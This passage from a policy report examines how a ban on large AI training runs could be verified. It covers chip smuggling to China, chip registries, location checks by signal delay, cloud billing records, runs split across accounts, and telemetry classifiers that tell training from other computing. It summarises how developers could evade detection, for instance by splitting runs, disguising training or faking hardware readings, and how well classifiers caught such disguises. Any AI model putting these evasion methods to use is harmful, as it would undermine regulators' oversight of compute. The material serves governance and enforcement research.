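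Investigators can also compare one country's export records with the other's import records. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though a gap can also arise when two customs offices classify or value the same goods differently. The comparison can show that a total is suspicious, but it doesn't identify individual shipments.

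Individual records identify shipments but cover far less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an investigative organisation in Washington, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

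Small purchases are hard to notice. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts, for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, 16 chips cost less than $500,000, an ordinary amount for a company to spend on computers.

### Export controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These export controls are the best available test of whether a government can track chips after they leave the factory. Several groups have estimated how many chips reached China despite them.

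Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips were smuggled into China, working from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, its analysts collected allegations from indictments and news reports, covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these came from one case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. The analysts discounted the total because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. They then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggled chips, with a median of 25 per cent. This gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025.

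At the receiving end, the analysts multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who avoided the open market. This gave a total of 700,000 chips by the end of 2025. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 660,000 chips, about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

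Part of this approach comes from CNAS (2025), a study by the think tank Center for a New American Security. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate into 2025. Epoch AI compares all three in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

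| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both later ones borrow from CNAS. Epoch AI's two methods also share some cases, so averaging them may make the range too narrow. The most important input is the detection rate, which the analysts chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Still, the allegations alone come close to 300,000, and reporters and prosecutors are unlikely to have found everything.

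A loss of 660,000 H100-equivalents is only about 3 per cent of the world's stock, but it would be enough for 660 clusters of 1,000 H100s, each able to reach the MIRI limit in a month. A ban with such a low threshold needs much more complete tracking than a policy meant to slow a rival down.

Export controls are in some ways harder to enforce than a treaty would be. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them and buyers need not hide. If China joined a ban, its police and customs officers would presumably help enforce it. Fewer dealers would then trade openly, but reporters and researchers would lose one of their main sources of evidence.

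Enforcers have a better record of detecting illegal chip shipments than of preventing them. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments, even if nobody stopped them at the time. This helps prosecutors, but it may come too late to prevent training, because a developer needs only weeks or months to train a model on chips that arrived unnoticed.

### Chip registries

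A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Scher and Thiergart would start with declarations by owners, physical counts and monitoring of factories. Inspectors would then use cameras or electronic checks to make sure that the chips stayed in place. Unlike a satellite search, this method works for sites of any size, but only for chips that are in the registry.

Concentrated ownership would make the first count easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But if 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3 per cent of the total, the total was about 22 million, and everyone else held over six million. Much of the work would be finding these other owners and checking their declarations.

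Manufacturers could not keep such a registry up to date by themselves. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud providers. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told US senators in December 2026 that the company requires its direct customers to obey export controls but sees very little of what happens to the chips after that. A useful registry would therefore need a law requiring every later seller and buyer to report transfers and broken or scrapped chips.

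Inspectors could then compare the chips a company had bought with those at its sites. This kind of comparison led reporters to question tens of thousands of chips imported by the Singaporean company Megaspeed. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that smugglers had deceived inspectors with duplicate serial numbers, so inspectors would have to authenticate the chips electronically as well as read the labels.

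Manufacturers' own checks also apply only to orders above a certain size. One broker told reporters that his $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the order, for 2,400 chips, as a case of diversion.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce, and measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

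maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a signal is sent to it, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the sender. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so if the inspector knows the signal went through fibre, the limit falls to 1,000 kilometres. Detours, busy networks and the chip's own processing add to the delay, so they can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit for fibre.

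Suppose a data centre near Kuala Lumpur has declared a chip, and the trusted server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. A reply within 5 milliseconds places the chip within 750 kilometres of Singapore, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there. A reply after 25 milliseconds would be a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling, because the chip could be in southern China or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. Inspectors could repeat the test and use servers in several places. Each reply time gives a circle around a server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

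Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and they expect that chips will need better protection against tampering before states can rely on the method. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot reply, so the rules would have to treat a long period without replies as a reason for a visit.

Nvidia has built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* quotes a company official who compares its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. The software could indicate which country a chip is in, which is enough for export controls, but a national regulator looking for an undeclared data centre needs an address. The software was to work first on Nvidia's Blackwell chips,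 which have better means of proving their identity than older models. Nvidia said it was examining options for the previous two generations, which include the H100. Customers install the software themselves, and Nvidia says it cannot use the software to control or disable a chip.

### From voluntary tracking to a legal duty

In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The US Commerce Department could then use the results in audits. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

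Even if all 100,000 chips were Blackwell B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, they would be only about 1 per cent of global capacity at the end of 2025. Nvidia had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or what would happen to a customer that refused, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The company could presumably stop supplying such a customer, but that would not recover the chips it had already sold.

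The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026, and the Senate put its own version into the annual defence bill, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

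In early December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the measure in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has done so every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), so the measure was likely to become law. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that argument became harder to make once Nvidia required tracking of its own customers.

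The act would leave a large gap in enforcing a ban on AI development because it applies to chips sent abroad, and Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A ban would need the same tracking for chips inside the country. Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip, and Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any.

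### The registration limit and small sites

Any registry needs a lower limit, or it would include people who own a computer for games or research. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to each group of chips. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if their connections carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task over any network. MIRI wanted the limit to be high enough that ordinary people would never exceed it by accident, but low enough that unregistered groups could not combine to train a dangerous model. It chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no home has a connection that fast, while developers usually rely on much faster links for training.

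Research on training over slow connections weakened that reasoning. If a developer spreads a training run over many sites, each may be too small to attract attention through its appearance, electricity use or purchases. The draft already prohibited this, since it counts chips that work together as one group wherever they are. But an inspector who found one of the sites would see a lawful number of chips, and the owner could deny any connection to the other sites.

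In April 2026, MIRI therefore added a limit on memory, which chips need to hold the model's weights and intermediate results during training. A group of chips must now also be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. This is the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The old rule let a site have 32 unregistered chips that were half as fast as an H100 but had just as much memory, while the new rule allows only 16.

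MIRI calculates that the change makes a secret training run at the scale of leading models cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so they are less certain than the arithmetic of the limit itself. Better training methods could also weaken the new limit, as they did the old one.

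Inspectors could not detect a secret network of small sites by size, so MIRI relies on registries, informants and inspections. It expects that governments would locate a very large share of existing chips when the treaty began, leaving few for a secret network. The registry is probably the strongest of the three safeguards, but chip smuggling despite export controls shows how much it depends on the first count. MIRI estimates that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites. At the limit of 16 H100-equivalents per site, 20,000 sites would hold 320,000, about half of Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips smuggled into China. A registry that missed those smuggled chips would miss enough hardware for such a network.

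Informants become more useful as the number of sites grows, because each site needs technicians to install and maintain its equipment. However, technicians who know only their own site may not realise what they are helping with. A bill that passed the US Senate would offer informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected in export-control cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

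Challenge inspections, made at short notice on suspicion, could connect one site to the rest of the network if inspectors found records of its communications. Random visits would achieve little, because a few thousand inspections would cover a tiny fraction of the buildings that could hold two servers. Inspectors would need a lead, such as a missing serial number, a chip that had stopped responding or a tip from a technician. MIRI concludes that the combined measures make such a network "highly unlikely" to stay secret. That is plausible for a network of tens of thousands of sites, but nobody has tested it. The conclusion would be weaker if better algorithms let a developer use only a few hundred sites.

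## Checking declarations against cloud records and logs

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the owners how the chips have been used. The cheapest way to check the answers is to review documents. A developer declares its training runs, and the regulator looks for contradictions within the declaration, then compares it with other companies' records. Cloud providers have some of the best records because they bill customers for time on their chips and so have their own reasons to measure it accurately.

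### What developers declare and what providers record

Article 52 of the EU AI Act already requires developers to make a kind of declaration by notifying the Commission. The JRC's *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training, and asks for clearer guidance on how certain they must be that a run will cross the threshold. Early notice is even more useful under a ban, because the regulator can still stop the run.

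To count the operations from both the model's design and the hardware, a regulator needs the number of parameters and training tokens, the type and number of chips, the hours they ran, their utilisation and the number format. The declaration should also name the data centre and the company that supplied the computing power, so that the regulator can ask that company to confirm the figures.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what cloud providers know about their customers' work, drawing largely on an earlier study by Heim and colleagues.

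| Record | Do providers keep it? | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses, devices, times of access | Yes | Who ran the job |
| Chips and servers reserved, and for how long | Yes, because customers request them in advance | Chip-hours |
| Traffic between servers, data sent in and out, energy used | Yes, to monitor the equipment | Whether the chips worked together, and how hard |
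| How busy each chip and its memory were | Some do | Utilisation |
| Code, training data and settings | No, to protect customers' privacy | Parameters and tokens |

A cloud provider can confirm most of the figures about the hardware but almost nothing about the model, while the developer knows both. By taking the hardware figures from the provider and the model figures from the developer, the regulator gets two estimates of the same run from companies that may not share an interest in deceiving it.

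### Comparing the two counts

The JRC study includes this comparison, which it calls concordance, among the possible ways to verify a declaration. Suppose a company declares a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and says the training took 6.4 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The model's design gives the first count:

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

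The hardware gives the second:

6.4 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 9.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The second count is 1.4 times the first, which matches the average disagreement in the JRC study. Work lost to hardware failures or a slightly optimistic utilisation figure could explain the difference. Both counts are below the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

Now suppose the hours are 60 million and everything else stays the same.

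| | 6.4 million hours | 60 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, from the model's design | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations, from the hardware | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Second count divided by the first | 1.4 | 13.6 |
| Electricity for the whole site | 11–13 gigawatt-hours | 104–122 gigawatt-hours |

The counts now differ more than tenfold. Both could be right only if the chips ran at about 3 per cent utilisation, far below the normal range. The declaration is almost certainly wrong or incomplete, but the comparison does not show what is missing. The company may have understated the number of tokens, used the same chips to serve customers, or trained a second model. The 53.6 million extra hours would be enough for a run of 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the size of Llama 3.1's. The regulator would have to ask for the logs of individual jobs to find out.

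Agreement between the two counts is much weaker evidence than disagreement. A company that supplies every figure can leave out the extra hours, and the remaining figures will look normal. It can also easily misstate utilisation, which outsiders usually cannot observe. The regulator needs at least one important figure from somebody else, such as the chip-hours on a cloud provider's invoices. It can count the parameters itself if the developer hands over the weights. The number of training tokens is harder to confirm, because neither the invoice nor the finished model shows it.

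The comparison can also miss violations smaller than its margin of error. In the first example, a regulator would accept the difference of 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations between the two counts as normal, even though it is nearly three times the total that the MIRI draft would allow for any training run. The comparison could therefore expose large violations by a large developer, but it would miss an illegal run hidden beside a much bigger lawful one. It would work better at a small company whose entire computing budget was close to the limit.

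Regulators also know less about what is normal for recent models. According to the JRC study, DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its computing power. The researchers based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with AI companies' employees. A regulator would need confidential figures from many honest developers before it could say how large a discrepancy should raise suspicion.

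### Know-your-customer checks

An invoice shows which account rented the chips, but the account may belong to a newly registered company. Know-your-customer checks try to identify the people behind it. They are modelled on anti-money-laundering law. In the United States, for example, the Customer Due Diligence Rule requires banks to collect information about a business account's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the business. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal by the Treasury's financial crime office to change, among other things, how often banks must collect this information. Cloud providers would also face the question of how often to check, since a customer could change hands in the middle of a training run.

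The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a similar duty for American cloud providers, which would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers who opened or kept an account. According to the National Law Review, a provider would first establish whether a customer and its beneficial owners were foreign. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defined a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. If a company had five equal owners, none would meet the 25 per cent threshold, so the provider would have to find out who runs the company.

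The proposal rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order also required developers to report directly to the government on their planned and current training runs above 10²⁶ operations, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of safety tests. Owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. By comparing the two sets of reports, officials could have noticed a company that declared a large cluster but no training runs. These duties lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

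A regulator enforcing a ban would need to extend know-your-customer checks to domestic customers, who can break the law as easily as foreign ones. The checks are useful mainly because they let investigators add up everything one customer has rented and give prosecutors someone to charge. They establish only who the customer is, so a well-known company with valid documents could still carry out an illegal training run.

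### The American rule on remote access

In November 2026, the United States made the supply of AI chips depend on checks of this kind. In third countries, Chinese companies had been renting chips that they could not lawfully import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Commerce Department released on 16 November, extends export controls to this practice. It took effect on 19 November.

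The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will give certain foreign companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit for a "significant volume" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, 990 times 16 is about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of these chips. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of 750.

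A limit on computing power at any one time does not restrict the total number of operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than six weeks. The rule might slow Chinese developers of the largest models, but regulators enforcing a ban with a low threshold would need to check much smaller customers or count their use over time.

Suppliers must obtain and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge under export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the data centre will not provide information about its customer checks, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning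 sign and resolve it before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts this more strongly, saying the government will presume that suppliers know of a prohibited use.

This arrangement could help enforce a ban because a company's silence is itself a reason to withhold chips, whereas investigators normally have to prove what a silent company did. It would help less with a data centre that already has all the chips it needs. The rule partly addresses this by covering later changes of use. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the limit after receiving the chips, its owner or operator must obtain a licence, even if it was not the original buyer, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days, until 17 February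 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

The checks also have to extend beyond the direct customer because, as Katten explains, the rule covers a customer who trains or provides models for a restricted company. A data centre may therefore have to learn who its customers' customers are, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that existing contracts may not entitle it to that information. Each intermediary also adds another set of records that could be false or missing.

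The rule requires no licence for computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. The company has to file a claim for this exception, but its identity and invoices cannot show that it used the chips for nothing else. Customer records are enough to enforce the rest of the rule, which depends on nationality and quantity, but checking this exception requires information about the computation itself.

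The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed such a bill, but the Bureau issued the rule under its existing powers. A legislature banning AI development could avoid this problem by writing the duty to check customers into the ban.

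### Training runs divided among accounts

Splitting a large payment into several small ones to avoid a bank's reporting limit is an offence known as structuring. Seferis and Fist examine the same tactic in computing. If a law prohibits runs above 10²⁴ operations and five accounts each perform 3 × 10²³, no single account crosses the limit, but together they perform 1.5 × 10²⁴.

They consider three scenarios. In the first, a developer splits the training into stages and passes the partly trained model from one account or provider to the next. They think this is the simplest and cheapest method, because the technical work barely changes. In the second, several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates. In the third, the developer disguises training as another kind of computing.

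The second scenario is technically harder. Seferis and Fist cite experiments in which researchers trained language models on separate groups of chips with about 1/500 of the usual communication and got nearly the same results. But the models had at most a billion parameters, and the experiments used four servers with eight H100s each. Seferis and Fist say nobody knows whether the method would work for the largest models. If it does, records of traffic between data centres will become less informative.

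Seferis and Fist rely on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can support the training of a leading model.
2. Providers can record the size and technical features of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

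Providers already meet much of the second and third assumptions. The fourth is only partly met, and it matters most because no provider can see what a customer has rented elsewhere. A central body could add up a customer's jobs across providers and look for connections between them. The November 2026 rule partly does this by combining the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unit, but it doesn't appear to combine what a customer rents from unrelated providers.

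Under these assumptions, Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting divided training runs is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They base this on an analysis of how different adversaries might behave, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether the assumptions are realistic. They aim to make secret training take at least three years, by which time other developers would have moved far ahead and society would have had time to respond. They do not claim that providers could stop every illegal run.

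That standard suits a regime that supervises AI development but is too lenient for a ban. If lawful developers had stopped, nobody would overtake a secret one, and its model could still be the most powerful in the world after three years. A ban would also have to cover many more providers. Perhaps fewer than ten can support the largest runs, but a great many companies could rent out the thousand or so H100s needed to break a limit of 10²⁴, and the central body would need reports from all of them.

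The reporting limit would have to be well below the legal limit on training, or the central body would receive no reports of the smaller parts of a divided run. But a low limit would also bring in reports on many ordinary jobs, and officials would need a way to choose which ones to examine. The customer's identity would help. Several large jobs by companies with the same beneficial owner deserve more attention than the same number by unrelated universities.

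### Developers that own their data centres

Cloud records are least useful for checking some of the most important developers. Google, Meta and Microsoft train models in their own data centres, so no independent supplier has to invoice them. A company's cloud division could produce usage records for its research division, but both answer to the same management, so comparing those records with the company's declaration would again mean comparing figures from a single source.

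Electricity bills provide an independent check on declarations. By the power estimates used to locate data centres, 60 million H100-hours would require at least 104 gigawatt-hours, while 6.4 million would require at most 13. If a site did nothing else, inspectors could easily distinguish the two using the power company's records. But a site with 100,000 H100s provides about 72 million chip-hours a month, so the operator could attribute the extra 53.6 million to its ordinary services. Inspectors can use the bill to calculate the most computing the site could have done, but not how much of it was training.

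To address undeclared runs, the JRC study also suggests monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. An employee who schedules jobs on a company's cluster would know about a large run that was missing from the declaration. Regulators could also require owners to keep tamper-evident logs, which would reveal later changes to an entry but not entries that were false from the start.

### Records in other countries

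The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company whose chip imports had made reporters suspicious, shows how long it can take to gather records across borders. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents checked the company's premises with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case, which was still open in November 2026. Meanwhile, Singapore was examining whether declarations about servers sent to Malaysia may have been false, and Malaysia was investigating whether chips had since left the country.

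The American investigators could approach Nvidia in the United States, but they visited Megaspeed with the help of local police. A developer could train several leading models during an investigation this long. A treaty could shorten the delay by requiring members to collect the same records in advance and hand them over on request. Malaysia was planning to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If it did, investigators could compare those figures with exporters' sales records.

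Without a treaty, the United States relies on its control over the chips. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls. These threats work best on countries that want more American chips. A country that makes its own would lose less by refusing to share its records.

### Commercial secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of these records private. A competitor can learn how a company builds its models from the number of parameters and training tokens, and a cloud provider's customer list is valuable to its rivals. Some countries' laws may also forbid disclosure. Applicants to a 2024 American programme that simplified chip exports to approved data centres were asked for their customer lists unless the law forbade it, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The November 2026 rule abolished the programme.

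A regulator can keep the figures confidential, as tax authorities do, but the companies would have to trust it to prevent leaks. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report code numbers instead of customers' names. For this to expose a training run split among providers, every provider would have to use the same code for the same customer. Somebody would have to keep the list that matches codes to companies, and under an international agreement, rival governments would have to agree on who keeps it.

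The code and training data are even more sensitive. According to Seferis and Fist, Heim and colleagues argued that chips could certify facts about a computing job without revealing its contents, and estimated that manufacturers would need two to four years to build in this feature. Until then, a regulator who wants to confirm the number of training tokens has to examine the developer's files or take the developer's word for it.

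## Telling training apart from other computing

An electricity bill cannot show how much of a site's computing was training, so inspectors also need to measure the chips while they work. Workload classification means inferring the kind of computation from signals such as power draw, network traffic or the chips' own usage readings. Recent experiments achieved high accuracy on ordinary jobs, but they used at most eight chips at a time. Results were less consistent when the researchers disguised the training.

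### What the chips do

During large-scale training, a cluster repeats the same steps, often about once a second:

1. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the network and measure the errors.
2. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the errors.
3. The chips exchange their corrections and combine them.
4. They update the weights and start on the next batch.

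No chip can start the next batch until all of them have finished, so thousands of chips speed up and pause together. Their power swings therefore add up instead of averaging out, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. In an example from *EasyRider* (2026), a job on 50,000 chips draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. The cluster also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume after a failure. Power can drop again while all the chips wait for the save to finish, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

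Inference has two main phases. The chip first reads the whole prompt at once, drawing 80 to 90 per cent of its rated power. It then writes the answer one token at a time, drawing 40 to 60 per cent because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), which gives these figures, found that a server's power closely follows the number of requests it is handling. Users send requests at different times, so the load has no common rhythm. Inference also has no backward pass or weight update.

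### Who can measure the signals

| Signal | What suggests training | Who can collect it | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the whole site | A rhythm of about one cycle a second | Electricity company, grid operator, or an inspector with a meter on the supply | When the site is busy, and how busy |
| Current into one chip | A brief dip at each weight update | An inspector with access to the server | Possibly the model's design |
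| Traffic between machines | Large, regular exchanges among all the chips | The operator, a cloud provider, or an inspector with access to the internal network | How the operator divides the work, and the data itself if unencrypted |
| Memory use and other hardware counters | Regular bursts of activity, and the way memory fills over time | The operator or a cloud provider | How heavily the chips work, but no code, data or weights |

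*How to Catch a GPU* reports no distinctive power signature for a 10 MW site, but its argument is about the size of the load. The way the load rises and falls over time is more informative, and could even link sites to one another. If a developer spreads one synchronised job over several campuses, all of them show the same pattern, as *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out. This would help inspectors detect small sites that each look lawful on their own, though probably less if the sites exchange updates only rarely.

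Traffic between machines is a strong clue to whether they are training a model, but it stays on the internal network. An observer outside the building could record only occasional downloads and uploads, which the operator can easily hide.

Measuring a single chip's current raises the most serious privacy problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover neural networks' design and weights, as well as users' text. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by using a sealed instrument that outputs only the type of work the chip is doing.

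Hardware counters expose less, but the operator's own software reports them, so someone who controls the machine could invent readings or replay old ones from a lawful job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores what inspectors could measure if they trusted neither the computer nor the chip. The method infers activity from delays in computing and memory access. These delays are more direct evidence that a chip is busy than of what it is doing.

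### Experiments with ordinary workloads

In the largest of the recent experiments, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. They recorded nine counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. The jobs included training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees.

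With data from all nine chip models, the classifier correctly labelled every new undisguised run. It was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on a chip model missing from the data. When the researchers instead left out one ordinary workload at a time, it averaged 97.6 per cent accuracy on the one left out. That figure is probably the best guide for a regulator, who will keep meeting unfamiliar software.

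Across almost all the runs, including 421 of disguised training, the classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate. It detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. It had to track the signals over time. In a separate test of 286 non-training set-ups, 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training.

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test servers handling many users at once. This is a large gap because these servers do much of the lawful work in AI data centres.

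Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, taking ten million readings a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The weight update stood out most, because it depends on memory speed and draws less power than the other steps. Accuracy fell only slightly when they kept one reading in 256, so inspectors may not need such a fast instrument.

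Inspectors are more likely to have a meter for a whole building than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this arrangement in a simulation. Its program divides five minutes of readings into 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then searches for a strong frequency that changes only slowly, as the rhythm of a training run does when chips overheat or the network slows down.

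When the meter took at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of lawful recordings. With one reading a second, it detected only a third of the runs.

These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training model assumes that power falls by about 30 per cent while the chips communicate, which is cautious compared with the 80 per cent in *EasyRider*. But Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference model themselves and did not check it against measurements, so the false-alarm rate at a real site could be quite different.

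### Tests with disguised training

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that a state could probably defeat classification based on power draw and similar signals. They thought temporary access to the operator's code would help, because it would let inspectors collect correctly labelled examples from that site. The later experiments are more encouraging, although none tested an adversary with a state's resources.

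Rahman and Tajdari alternated between disguising training and improving the classifier for five rounds. They then tested each of 20 types of disguise on a classifier fitted to the other 19. The average detection rate was 92.2 per cent, but the rate for the hardest type was 42.6 per cent. The classifier detected every run that used a disguise already included in its data.

The classifier was also easier to evade when it was not secret. In the last round, the researchers designed disguises with full knowledge of the existing classifier, and some escaped it up to 94 per cent of the time. A regulator would therefore have to protect its classifier from leaks and keep updating it. It would also need chips whose counters the operator cannot alter, as Rahman and Tajdari assumed throughout.

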